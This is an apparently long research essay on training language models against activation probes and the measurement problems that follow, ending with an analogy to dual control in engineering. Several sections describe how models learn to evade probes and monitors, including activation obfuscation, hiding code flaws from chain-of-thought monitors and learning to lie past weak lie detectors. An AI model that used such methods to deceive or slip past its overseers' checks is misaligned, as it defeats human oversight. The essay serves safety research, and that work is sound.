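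Random labeling mistakes mostly average out when a probe is fitted, but consistent mistakes and accidental patterns in the texts remain after every refit. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for harmful prompts had learned phrasing and trigger words. The researchers replaced the dangerous part of each prompt, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", and the probes correctly classed only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy on the two sets they tested rose to between 83% and 100%.

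Their probes read the last token of a prompt, so the results may not fully apply to probes that read responses. Still, the September study contains a hint of the same thing. When a freshly fitted probe scored a dessert recipe written by the trained Llama, the word "bomb" got the highest scores. The study presents this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable, but the probe could equally be responding to the word itself.

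Misbehaviour that leaves little trace in the text would be harder still. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or reasoning that mentioned it, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

### Labels for honesty are less secure

A harmfulness label stays correct as the model changes, because a recipe for a poison is dangerous whoever wrote it. A label for lying may become wrong, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. The study fitted its honesty probes to examples of instructed deception, in which a model lies because it was told to. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such behaviour may be role-play or obedience, with no intention of misleading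 anyone.

They have the same doubt about MASK. One of its prompts casts the model as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its own posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. A developer who labelled the claim a lie could be wrong, because the model may believe it. If training changes the model's beliefs, refitting will keep training the probe on outdated labels.

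The improvement on MASK still has some value, because users benefit when a model stops inventing evidence that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. But it is weak evidence about a model that deceives for its own reasons.

### Does refitting select against readable models?

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of two of the studies discussed here, objects to regular refitting. He argues that if a model learns to evade a frozen probe, a new probe will probably work afterwards. Regular refitting defeats every evasion that a new probe can correct, so the training may produce a model that is hard to probe at all. Nanda accepts that refitting would probably make the training more effective, which the September results support.

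One commenter asked why refitting the probe should make an unreadable encoding more likely. The commenter argued that a model that has already shifted its activations in a way a new probe can read will probably shift them in a similar way again. Nanda answered that repeated refitting applies much more optimisation pressure to "the property of being probeable".

Nanda's argument is stronger than the commenter's because refitting changes which shifts reduce the loss. The optimiser treats the probe as fixed, so no single update is directed at producing an encoding that no linear probe can read. But such an encoding would lower the loss for longer than a uniform shift, which lowers it only until the next refit. The commenter's prediction assumes that the model will keep making shifts that no longer lower the loss.

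An idealised calculation for the September study's loss suggests that the strength of this pressure depends on the design. The calculation assumes that detectable harmful tokens score 1, harmless ones score −1, and half of the prompts are harmful.

| State of the model | Loss on answers to harmful prompts | Loss on answers to harmless prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, readable | 2 | 0 | 1 |
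| Harmful answers, nothing readable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answers that look harmless, labelled texts still readable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When no linear probe can separate the labelled texts, the best fit sets all the weights to zero, and with b = 0 every token adds 1. Making the texts inseparable is therefore no better for the model than having the probe detect its harmful answers, because it raises the loss on harmless answers as much as it lowers the loss on harmful ones. The third row shows the more worrying solution, in which the model encodes its own harmful answers differently from the labelled ones. This lowers the loss as much as good behaviour does, and a probe tested only on labelled texts would still look excellent.

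A network can become hard to read when it is trained against a constantly refitted probe. In *toy model of activation obfuscation*, a small network trained this way ended up with a feature that a new linear probe could barely detect (AUROC 0.62). The network could not do its task without that feature, so it could not satisfy the probe by dropping it, which would have been the equivalent of good behaviour. Dingeto had earlier made content unreadable in language models, though with a different training objective.

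Most harmful requests have a harmless response available. Nanda makes the related point that gradient descent generally tends to take the easiest route. A safeguard therefore only has to be harder to break than the desired behaviour is to learn, which is a much lower bar than being unbreakable.

### What the fresh probes can tell us

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to each selected checkpoint and tested them on 250 held-out labelled examples of each kind. These are the AUROCs at the best layer:

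| Regime | Mistral, 1 linear probe | Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | Llama, 1 linear probe | Llama, 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Retrained | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

AUROC fell slightly in the runs with 16 probes, but by almost the same amount whether or not the researchers refitted them, so refitting is an unlikely cause. Wehner and Fritz had also found that new probes recovered high accuracy after training. These results are evidence against the prediction that refitting quickly makes a model's internals unreadable to probes.

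A small piece of evidence points the other way. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that new probes still separated harmful from harmless activations at every layer. In the September version, some later layers became harder to read when the researchers retrained the probe from scratch at each step.

The runs were also very short, with 50 steps of 16 responses each, or 800 responses in total, compared with 102,400 in Wong and colleagues' coding run. Nanda is concerned about pressure that accumulates, and we can't infer much about thousands of refits from a result after 50.

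A longer run would still not show how well the probes detect the model's own misbehaviour. The main test used labelled texts from the same source as the refits, and another test used the training prompts with answers written by the original model. These tests would miss the third row of the loss table, where harmful answers look harmless to the probe but it can still classify the labelled texts. For harmfulness, the StrongREJECT judge covers much of this gap, because it scored the trained models' actual responses and found little harm in them. Developers would not have this check for the misbehaviour they most want probes to detect, which is the kind a judge can't recognise from the text.

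The honesty results come closest to that situation. New probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out examples of instructed deception. On MASK, their AUROC was 0.72 for the model trained with linear probes and 0.69 for the one trained with non-linear probes, compared with 0.73 before training. With 100 examples of each kind, that decline could be due to chance. But probes detected these lies poorly even before training, so the similar scores afterward give little evidence about whether a developer could catch the lies that remained.

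## Keeping a measurement outside the training signal

Refitting keeps a probe up to date, but its scores still steer training. A developer can instead keep part of the measurement where training can't affect it, such as the copy of the model that the probe reads, a second probe, or a random sample of responses that people check. The calculations below for second probes, audits and corrections are newly derived from the earlier model of training, not taken from published experiments.

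### Reading a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as medicine and law. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the chance that each is false.
2. If that chance is at least 70%, the model reviews the claim in a separate exchange. It can maintain the claim, retract it or correct it.
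3. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections. Both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text of the review.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on these grades, for 360 steps in all.

The labels for all four probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked about 5 million claims using web search and found 23% of them unsupported.

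The finished system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This figure includes the effect of reviews generated while the model answers. The system drafts 32 reviews of each suspect claim and keeps the best. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any review. Another 35 came from inserting the reviews into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the reviews fixing or withdrawing individual claims. Much of the gain from inserting reviews doesn't require training. Prasad and colleagues report in a companion post that the original model made 24.9% fewer false claims this way.

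The 10% is still interesting because the reward graded only the reviews, not the original answers. It doesn't seem to come from the model saying less, since the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents errors caused by changes in the trained model's activations, but not errors the probe would have made on the same text from the start. If the probe scores corrections too high when they contain an exact date, it will do so at every step, and training will make exact dates more common whether or not they are correct.

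Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes would work on the trained model. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 reviews, reading the frozen copy's activations in one condition and the trained model's in the other. The success rates were essentially the same, which is some evidence against harmful drift. But the result comes from a single seed, and picking the best of 32 depends only on the order of the scores, so the test would not detect a uniform shift. It also can't reveal text that a probe scores wrongly on both sets of activations, because the same overrated correction would be picked in both conditions.

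The share of successful reviews, as graded by Gemini, rose during training, which is better evidence on that point. But the probes had learned to imitate Gemini's labels, and the evaluation reused the prompts and tools that produced those labels. If Gemini consistently accepts a certain kind of false correction, the probes will learn to reward it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers had Gemini verify each claim twice and kept only the labels that agreed, which removes random mistakes but not consistent ones. They also audited the results by hand. A full evaluation by fact-checkers who had no part in the labelling would be more convincing.

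The probes that find and classify claims were never part of the reward, although they determined which claims the model reviewed. When applied to the trained model's activations, they caught 61% of its false claims in answers without inserted reviews, and 88% of their flags were correct. Running them on the original model at the same cutoff would show whether training had made them less accurate.

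A frozen copy can also be unreliable for properties that depend on belief, such as lying. It interprets a text as the original model would, so it may miss a lie about something the trained model learned later. This probably matters little for 360 steps of training on factual claims, but it could matter a lot for a long run in which an agent learns how its environment works.

### A second probe with related errors

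A held-out probe stays out of the reward, so training doesn't select for its mistakes directly. It may still select for them indirectly, if the two probes tend to make the same mistakes. Write the two scores as

s₁ = m + e₁ (used in training)

s₂ = m + e₂ (held out)

and let ρ be the correlation between e₁ and e₂ before training, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Suppose that both errors are independent of m and jointly normal. Multiplying probabilities by exp(−λ·e₁) then moves the average of e₂ by −λ times its covariance with e₁, so

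change in average s₂ = (c − λ)·var(m) − λ·ρ·σ₁·σ₂

With c = 1.2, λ = 1 and all variances equal to 1, misbehaviour rises by 0.2 and the training probe's score falls by 0.8, as before. The held-out score depends on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Change in held-out error | Change in held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

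When misbehaviour rises, the held-out score also rises if the held-out and training probes' errors are unrelated, but it falls if the correlation between those errors, ρ, exceeds 0.2. Adding held-out probes doesn't help if each has the same correlation with the training probe. Ten probes with ρ = 0.5 would give an average change of −0.3, the same as one probe, and their agreement might falsely reassure a developer.

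The scores alone can't determine ρ. Suppose each score has a variance of 2 before training and their covariance is 1.5. These values fit var(m) = 1 with error variances of 1 and ρ = 0.5, but they also fit var(m) = 1.5 with error variances of 0.5 and ρ = 0. A developer needs trusted labels to calculate the errors and check whether they are correlated.

Two probes can share a blind spot even when their correlation is low, because rare mistakes have little effect on the correlation. In the earlier example, a strong penalty left 110 bad rollouts, of which 100 belonged to a type that the training probe missed. A held-out probe that also caught 99% of bad rollouts before training would catch about 109 of the 110 if its misses were unrelated to the training probe's. It would catch about 60 if it missed half of those 100, and only 10 if it missed all of them.

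Probes are likely to share mistakes when they share labels, training texts or activations. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes, for example, learned from the same text classifier as their training probes. Using a different model may not be enough, since Wong and colleagues' held-out judges got worse along with the judge used in training.

Developers can also save a detector for the end of training and start again if the model fails, as *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* recommends. In the essay's example, one training idea in ten works. A model that passes the test has a 50% chance of being aligned, and it takes about 5.6 attempts on average to get a model that passes. If the developer adds a second, equally accurate test whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned, and getting one takes about 11 attempts.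 If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 50%.

These figures assume that some of the ideas work. The essay concedes that if only 1% of them work, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. One reader added that the ideas will probably succeed or fail together, in which case trying more of them would help less than calculated.

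### Whether to train on the second probe as well

A developer with two good probes could use both in the penalty. A reply to that essay, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept out of it, and that the choice of which to train on affects how well a developer can measure alignment afterwards.

In the normal example, the second probe should be left out of the penalty. If the penalty uses the average of two scores with unrelated errors, the pressure on m is still c − λ, so misbehaviour still rises by 0.2. The average score falls by 0.3 instead of 0.8, which is less misleading but still in the wrong direction. If the second probe had been left out, it would have correctly shown a rise.

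Adding a second probe to the training penalty helps when it catches types of misbehaviour that the first one misses. If each probe misses 1% of bad rollouts and their misses are unrelated, only one bad rollout in 10,000 gets past both. Penalising a flag from either probe can then reduce misbehaviour by up to 10,000-fold, compared with up to 100-fold for one probe. But once both probes are used in training, the developer needs another way to check the result.

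The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that supports using several monitors. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide flaws in code from a monitor that read the code, a monitor that also read the model's reasoning, or both. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past either monitor alone, but could not get past both together. These monitors read text instead of activations, so the result may not carry over to pairs of probes.

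### Random audits

The most direct way to learn the average error is a random audit. The developer picks responses at random and has someone investigate each one thoroughly enough to establish m, perhaps by checking every factual claim or running the code against hidden tests. Because the selection doesn't depend on the scores, the audited responses represent what the model currently produces, including responses the probe misreads.

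If the true rate of misbehaviour is 2% and the developer audits 2,000 responses, the standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98/2,000) = 0.0031

or about 0.3 percentage points. Most audits of this size would find a rate between 1.4% and 2.6%. That is good enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and it costs the same whether the model wrote ten thousand responses or ten million.

Rare misbehaviour is much harder to measure. If the true rate is 0.1%, an audit of 2,000 responses will find two cases on average, and none 13% of the time. Finding none would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15%. Auditing only flagged responses would turn up more cases but wouldn't reveal what the probe misses.

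The probe can reduce the number of responses that need auditing, even after training has biased its scores. The average of m equals the average score over all responses minus the average error, so the audit only has to estimate the average error. With n audited responses, the standard error of the estimate is sd(e)/√n instead of sd(m)/√n. For the accurate probe in the earlier example, with var(m) = 1.8 and var(e) = 0.2, this reduces the number of audits needed by a factor of nine. For the noisy probe, whose variances were equal, the number stays the same. Both estimates are unbiased because the developer measures the error on current responses instead of assuming it hasn't changed.

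All of this depends on the labels being right. If the auditors consistently accept a kind of bad response that the probe also accepts, the audit has the same weakness as a held-out probe with a positive ρ. The labels also have to stay out of the reward, or training will select for the auditors' mistakes.

### Varying the penalty at random

An audit measures how much misbehaviour there is, but not how much of the change the penalty caused. In the normal example at λ = 1, an audit would show that misbehaviour had risen by 0.2, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the penalty caused the increase.

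Here the developer can use an instrument, as an engineer would with the thermostat's dial. Assign the penalty weight to each training run by lottery, then audit every run. Suppose that half of the runs get λ = 0.5 and half get λ = 1.5:

| Penalty weight λ | Change in score | Change in misbehaviour, from audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| 1.5 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| Difference | −2.0 | −1.0 |

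Dividing the differences gives 0.5, so each point that the penalty takes off the score brings half a point of real improvement. In general,

cov(λ, average m)/cov(λ, average s) = var(m)/(var(m) + var(e))

which is 0.5 whenever the two variances are equal. For the accurate probe it is 0.9. Varying λ couldn't distinguish these probes from their scores alone, but it can when the developer also has audits.

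Setting the penalty by lottery matters. Suppose that one task has c = 0.8 and another has c = 1.6, and the developer sets a heavier penalty where the incentive to cheat is stronger, with λ equal to c in each case. Misbehaviour then stays the same on both tasks while the scores fall by 0.8 and 1.6. Comparing the two tasks would wrongly suggest that the penalty achieves nothing, because the stronger incentive to cheat offsets the heavier penalty.

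The two weights should also be far apart. With 2,000 audits at each weight and perfectly repeatable runs, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.016 for weights of 0.5 and 1.5, but 0.16 for weights of 0.95 and 1.05. Real runs vary with the random seed, so the number of runs will usually limit precision more than the number of audits will. Randomising within a single run would take less compute, but what the model learns from heavily penalised prompts may affect its behaviour on the others, which would make the comparison less clear.

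If training only reweights responses, one run can give a rough estimate of how much true misbehaviour, m, falls for each unit drop in the score, s. A small increase in λ then lowers the average of m at a rate of cov(m, s) and the average of s at a rate of var(s). The ratio cov(m, s)/var(s) is the slope of a line fitted to the audited responses, with s on the horizontal axis and m on the vertical axis. If misbehaviour falls less in randomised runs than this slope predicts, the penalty is probably lowering scores in some other way, such as by changing how the model encodes the same text.

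### Adding the error back

The indirect method in control engineering removes the effect of feedback by algebra, using knowledge of the controller. A developer knows the reward rule, so a similar correction is possible. In the normal example, the average error falls by λ·var(e), and adding this back gives

change in average m = change in average s + λ·var(e)

For the noisy probe at λ = 1, this is −0.8 + 1.0 = +0.2, and for the accurate probe it is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. Both values are correct. Since the two probes produce identical scores, var(e) has to come from another source, such as trusted labels on responses from before training.

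With 200 such labels, the standard error of var(e) is about 10% of its value. The noisy probe's corrected estimate would then be 0.2 ± 0.1, so even a fairly good measurement of the errors leaves some doubt about whether misbehaviour rose.

The correction also assumes that reward is measured in units of β, the strength of the KL penalty. Otherwise, the term to add is λ·var(e)/β. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum of its objective. If a run stops when the error has shifted only half as far as it would at the optimum, the developer will add 1.0 where 0.5 was needed. Finally, it assumes that m and e are independent, which they aren't if the probe makes larger errors on worse responses. In that case, the developer can use the labels to calculate the covariance between the error and the total reward, which gives the shift in the average error if everything is jointly normal.

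Blind spots, where the measurement misses a type of misbehaviour, are a more serious problem. In one version of the earlier example, misbehaviour earned so much task reward that it rose from 1.0% to 1.1% of responses, while flags fell from about 1.0% to 0.1%. The missed type was so rare before training that var(e) was only about 0.0001. With a penalty of 6.9, the correction adds less than 0.1 percentage points, so the developer would estimate that misbehaviour had fallen to about 0.2%. An audit of 2,000 responses would find 22 bad ones on average, compared with about 4 if that estimate were right. The correction is therefore more useful for predicting a penalty's effect before a run than for replacing an audit afterwards.

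### The dispute over training on internals

Some AI safety writers think developers should not train on measurements of a model's internals at all. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training with interpretability techniques "the Most Forbidden Technique". He would train only on a model's final output, because developers discover misbehaviour by examining how the model produced that output, and training on the techniques they use to do so would destroy the evidence they most need.

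Nanda calls forbidding training on internals an isolated demand for rigour. All training for good behaviour optimises against some imperfect measure, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on internals. Internals may also be the easiest place to specify some goals, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not because someone is watching. Nanda also questions how much would be lost by training on internals, since it isn't settled that interpretability works as a final test, and Nanda doesn't yet trust any lie detector.

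The researcher Bronson Schoen replied that developers need, above all, a detector that training has not touched. A developer who trains on behaviour can still examine the model's written reasoning and then its internals. One who trains on internals has no deeper level left to examine, so finding no misbehaviour may only mean that the internals have become misleading. Schoen also expects AI companies to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it does harm, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and if linear probes stop working, non-linear probes or other methods may still work.

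Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, makes a similar argument in the company's essay. He accepts that simply backpropagating through a probe tends to ruin it, and offers the frozen copy as one remedy. He also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute, while a test before release can use slow, compute-intensive ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model. He also concedes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent information, which limits how different the two sets can be. That shared assumption is a reason to expect a positive ρ in the calculation above.

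Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the obvious way of training on a model's internals, but thinks another design might avoid the problem. He sees the brain as already using its internals as a reward, because human compassion responds to what a person believes about a friend's suffering, even when the friend is far away. The reward changes what the person wants, while a separate process updates what the person believes, so the reward doesn't directly push the beliefs to become unreadable. Byrnes notes that today's language models don't separate beliefs from desires in this way. In a correction, he added that such a system will still learn to repeat a deceptive plan that happens not to set off the detector. Similarly, training doesn't directly push the frozen copy to become unreadable, but the model being trained can still learn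 deception that the detector misses.

Experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how the training is designed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a study by the research organisation FAR, in which models trained by reinforcement learning with a lie detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies ended up lying more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, a strong KL penalty, or preference training, they lied less than 25% of the time. This is evidence against the strongest form of the ban, but a lying rate of up to 25% does not solve the problem, and FAR could measure that rate only because the researchers knew which answers were lies.

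Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and a critic of Goodfire's plans, proposes that developers may train on some measures of alignment if they keep others and never train on those or anything remotely similar. People on both sides could accept this condition. Mowshowitz's rule meets it by reserving all of a model's internals, while McGrath's split meets it only if the two sets of tools make sufficiently unrelated mistakes. The normal example suggests that this can be hard to achieve, since a correlation of just over 0.2 gave the held-out score the wrong sign.

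A reader of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed training a model against one of several methods for detecting misalignment, then measuring how much less often the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at catching the misbehaviour that remains. The results would help settle how strictly a measurement must be kept out of training. McGrath's split would offer little protection if linear probes, non-linear probes and investigating agents all got worse together. If only the method used in training got worse, Mowshowitz's rule would be stricter than necessary.

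## Dual control and the cost of keeping a probe testable

Successful training leaves little misbehaviour for an audit to find, so checking a probe becomes laborious just when its scores look best. Engineers have a similar problem when a controller keeps a system so steady that they can learn little from the records about how the system works. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum began to develop a theory of this conflict between controlling a system and learning about it, which he called dual control.

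### Steering and learning at once

Acting on a system changes it, and the response also provides information about it. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, describe how an input therefore affects both present performance and, through the information available to later decisions, future performance. Controlling the system well now can conflict with learning about it. Someone using an unfamiliar shower learns most by turning the tap a long way, but may get scalded.

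Take a sealed room, which keeps all its excess warmth:

y′ = y + b·u + e

Here y is the current excess temperature, y′ is the excess one step later, u is the change in heating power, and e is fresh noise with a variance of 1. The engineer wants to keep the average of y² low but doesn't know b. Her estimate, b̂, is 1, and its variance, P, is 4. If her uncertainty is normally distributed, b has a 31% chance of being negative. The room is now one degree too warm, so y = 1.

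Certainty equivalence means treating the estimate as if it were the truth. If b were exactly 1, the action u = −1 would remove the excess. Ritschel notes in *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2026), a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, that engineers assume this principle for convenience and that it doesn't guarantee the best result in adaptive control.

Caution means allowing for the uncertainty. The expected value of y′² is

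(y + b̂·u)² + P·u² + 1

The term P·u² is the cost of pushing hard on a heater of unknown strength. The whole expression is lowest at

u = −b̂·y/(b̂² + P) = −1/5 = −0.2

Probing means taking a stronger action than the cautious one in order to learn b. With unit noise, one reading after an action u reduces the variance of b from P to P/(1 + P·u²). The cautious action leaves a variance of 4/1.16 = 3.45, while u = −1 leaves 4/5 = 0.8.

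| First action | Expected y² after one step | Variance of b afterwards | Expected total of y² over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 4.6 |
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.45 | 4.4 |
| −0.3 | 1.85 | 2.94 | 4.3 |
| −1 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 7.0 |

The two-step totals are numerical calculations for this invented example. They assume that the engineer updates her estimate after the first step and then acts cautiously, which is the best policy when no later step can benefit from what she learns. Over two steps, the best first action is about −0.3, 1.5 times as strong as the cautious one. The certainty-equivalent action reveals far more about b because it ignores the risk, but the information isn't worth that risk over so short a period. A longer period would favour larger experiments, since the engineer could use the knowledge for longer.

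### How caution can stop learning

Suppose instead that b̂ is 0, with the same variance of 4. The cautious action is then zero, so the next temperature contains no information about b. The estimate stays at 0, and the engineer does nothing at the next step either. She would never discover that the room was easy to control, even if the true b were 2.

An estimate near zero is almost as bad. With b̂ = 0.1, the cautious action is −0.025, which reduces the variance only from 4 to 3.99. If the heater's ageing adds 0.05 to the variance at each step, the engineer becomes less certain over time. Meanwhile, the temperature wanders. Once the room is 10 degrees too warm, the cautious action reaches −0.25 and the variance falls to 3.2, so learning resumes only after control has failed. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, a term that dates back at least to Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon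 in Adaptive Control* (1971). Ritschel considers cautious control unsuitable in general for systems whose parameters change over time because of this phenomenon.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, tested several methods on two-step problems with an unknown gain, using 10,000 simulated runs for each action evaluated. In one problem, the initial estimate of the gain was zero. Four methods, including certainty equivalence, set the first action to zero, and their average cost was 24.10. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own method, which approximates the value of future information, set it to 2.40, with a cost of 18.70. The best first action was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60.

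In the other six problems, a simpler method that allowed for uncertainty but ignored future learning beat theirs every time, by about 1% to 8%. The estimate wasn't zero in those problems, so ordinary control revealed something about the gain by accident, and there was only one later step to use any extra knowledge. Deliberate experiments therefore seem most worthwhile when normal operation reveals almost nothing.

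### Why engineers rarely compute the best policy

In principle, dynamic programming finds the best balance by working backwards. It finds the best last action for every possible situation, then the best action before that, and so on. The Bellman equation describes each step:

V(now) = the minimum over u of the average of [y′² + V(next)]

V is the lowest expected cost from a situation onwards, where a situation includes the engineer's beliefs as well as the temperature. For the heater, a situation is described by the three numbers y, b̂ and P. A grid with 100 values of each has a million points. A system with ten unknown parameters has ten estimates and 55 variances and covariances, so its grid would need over 10¹³⁰ points. There is usually no formula to use instead. *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control* (Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark, 1999) attributes the difficulty to the need to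 alternate between minimising and averaging.

Small or special cases are easier to solve. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986) gives a numerical solution for a system like the sealed room. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives an explicit policy for the worst case in a system with one input. The policy adds a random component to the action until there is enough data, then follows certainty equivalence. Rantzer assumes that only the effect of the input is unknown, partly because an engineer can't learn that effect without using the input.

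For other systems, Ritschel lists several workable substitutes, such as setting a minimum size for the action, capping the uncertainty or adding a test signal. Another is to reward information. If the reward is ρ times the ratio of the old variance to the new one, the best one-step action for the heater is

u = −b̂·y/(b̂² + (1 − ρ)·P)

Ritschel's version of ρ is smaller by one. A ρ of 0 gives the cautious action, −0.2, and a ρ of 1 gives −1. A ρ of 0.5 gives −0.33, close to the best first action over two steps. But when b̂ is 0, any ρ below 1 still gives an action of zero, so a minimum action or a test signal protects more reliably against turn-off.

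### The cheapest sufficient experiment

Experiment designers traditionally looked for the most accurate model they could get within fixed limits on the experiment. In *Least costly identification experiment for control* (2006), Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues instead fixed how accurate the model must be for its purpose, then minimized the length of the experiment, the loss of performance while it runs, or both.

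An engineer can trade the length of an experiment against the size of its test signal. In an earlier example, the standard error of b was sd(e)/(sd(r)·√N), so an experiment four times as long needs a test signal half as large to reach the same standard error. Bombois, Scorletti and Van den Hof (2005), in *Least Disturbing Closed-Loop Identification Experiment for Control*, show that a long enough experiment may need no test signal if the controller is complex enough for the system's own noise to supply the excitation.

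Rojas, Agüero and colleagues (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Least Costly and Traditional Experiment Design for Control*, prove that the two approaches lead to the same designs, apart from a scale factor. They also note that the best experiment typically depends on the unknown system. An engineer therefore needs a rough first experiment to design a good second one.

*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification with Output Perturbation Limits* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) simulated a method that updates the experiment's design as data arrive. A standard random test signal often moved the output by more than 25% of its set point. The new method kept the disturbance within limits the user chose, but tighter limits led to larger errors in the estimated parameters.

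### When feedback improves the experiment

Feedback can bias an estimate, but it can also make an experiment more precise. Gustavsson and colleagues found this earlier for a first-order system with limited output variance. *Choosing Between Open- and Closed-Loop Experiments in Linear System Identification* (Agüero and Goodwin, 2007) shows that, for a general class of systems, closed-loop experiments are optimal when output power is limited. For a broad class of systems, open-loop experiments are optimal when the input is limited.

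The draughty room from earlier, with a = −0.8 and b = 0.5, illustrates both results. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and the people in the room will tolerate a temperature variance of 3. Without feedback, the noise produces a variance of 1/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.78, which leaves only 0.22 for the test signal. A thermostat with a gain of 1.6 cancels the warmth carried over from the previous step. The noise then contributes only 1, leaving 2 for the test signal.

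| Experiment | Variance of the test signal | Variance of the power | Standard error of b, 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop, temperature variance 3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Closed loop, temperature variance 3 | 8 | 15.7 | 0.035 |
| Open loop, power variance 15.7 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 0.025 |

Feedback makes the estimate five times as precise under the limit on temperature. The open-loop experiment is better if power is limited instead, but the temperature variance would rise to nearly 14.

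The best way to collect data also depends on what the model is for. *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* (Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne, 1996) considers engineers who identify a system in order to design a controller for it. They can collect some of the data in open loop, design a provisional controller, and collect the rest with that controller running. With enough data, and if the model can represent the true system, the final controller is better than if they had collected all the data in open loop.

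### How success removes the test cases

Applying these ideas to probes is a new argument by analogy, not a published result. A penalty on a probe's score resembles a controller that suppresses misbehaviour. If the penalty works, few bad responses remain, and a developer needs those to measure the probe's recall.

Suppose training has reduced misbehaviour to 0.1% of rollouts. An audit of 10,000 random rollouts will contain about 10 bad ones. If the probe flags 8 of those 10, the estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The same audit measures the false-positive rate much more precisely, because it includes about 9,990 good rollouts.

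To measure a recall of 80% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the developer needs about 64 bad rollouts:

| Rate of misbehaviour | Rollouts to audit |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,280 |
| 1% | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 640,000 |

If behaviour improves tenfold, the check takes ten times as much work. A developer who responds to low scores by auditing less is in a similar position to the engineer whose estimate is zero. He finds no new evidence about the probe, so he has no reason to change course. His position may be worse than the engineer's, because training keeps selecting responses that the probe underrates, whereas a heater doesn't change just because nobody is testing it.

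A developer following least costly identification would first decide what the measurement is for. They may only need to know whether the probe's recall is still about 90% or has fallen to 50%, and 10 bad rollouts are enough for a rough test of that. If the developer trusts the probe when it catches at least 8 of the 10, a probe with 90% recall will fail about 7% of the time, and one with 50% recall will pass about 5% of the time.

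### Ways to get the cases back

| Method | What it reveals | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison run without the penalty | Recall on the misbehaviour that the task itself encourages | Another training run, plus labels | Recall may be much lower on cases that survive the penalty |
| Varied penalty weights | How recall changes as the pressure rises | Several runs, with an audit of each | The trend may not continue at the full penalty |
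| Supplied test cases | Whether the probe still detects known kinds of misbehaviour | Low, once the cases exist | New kinds of misbehaviour go unnoticed |
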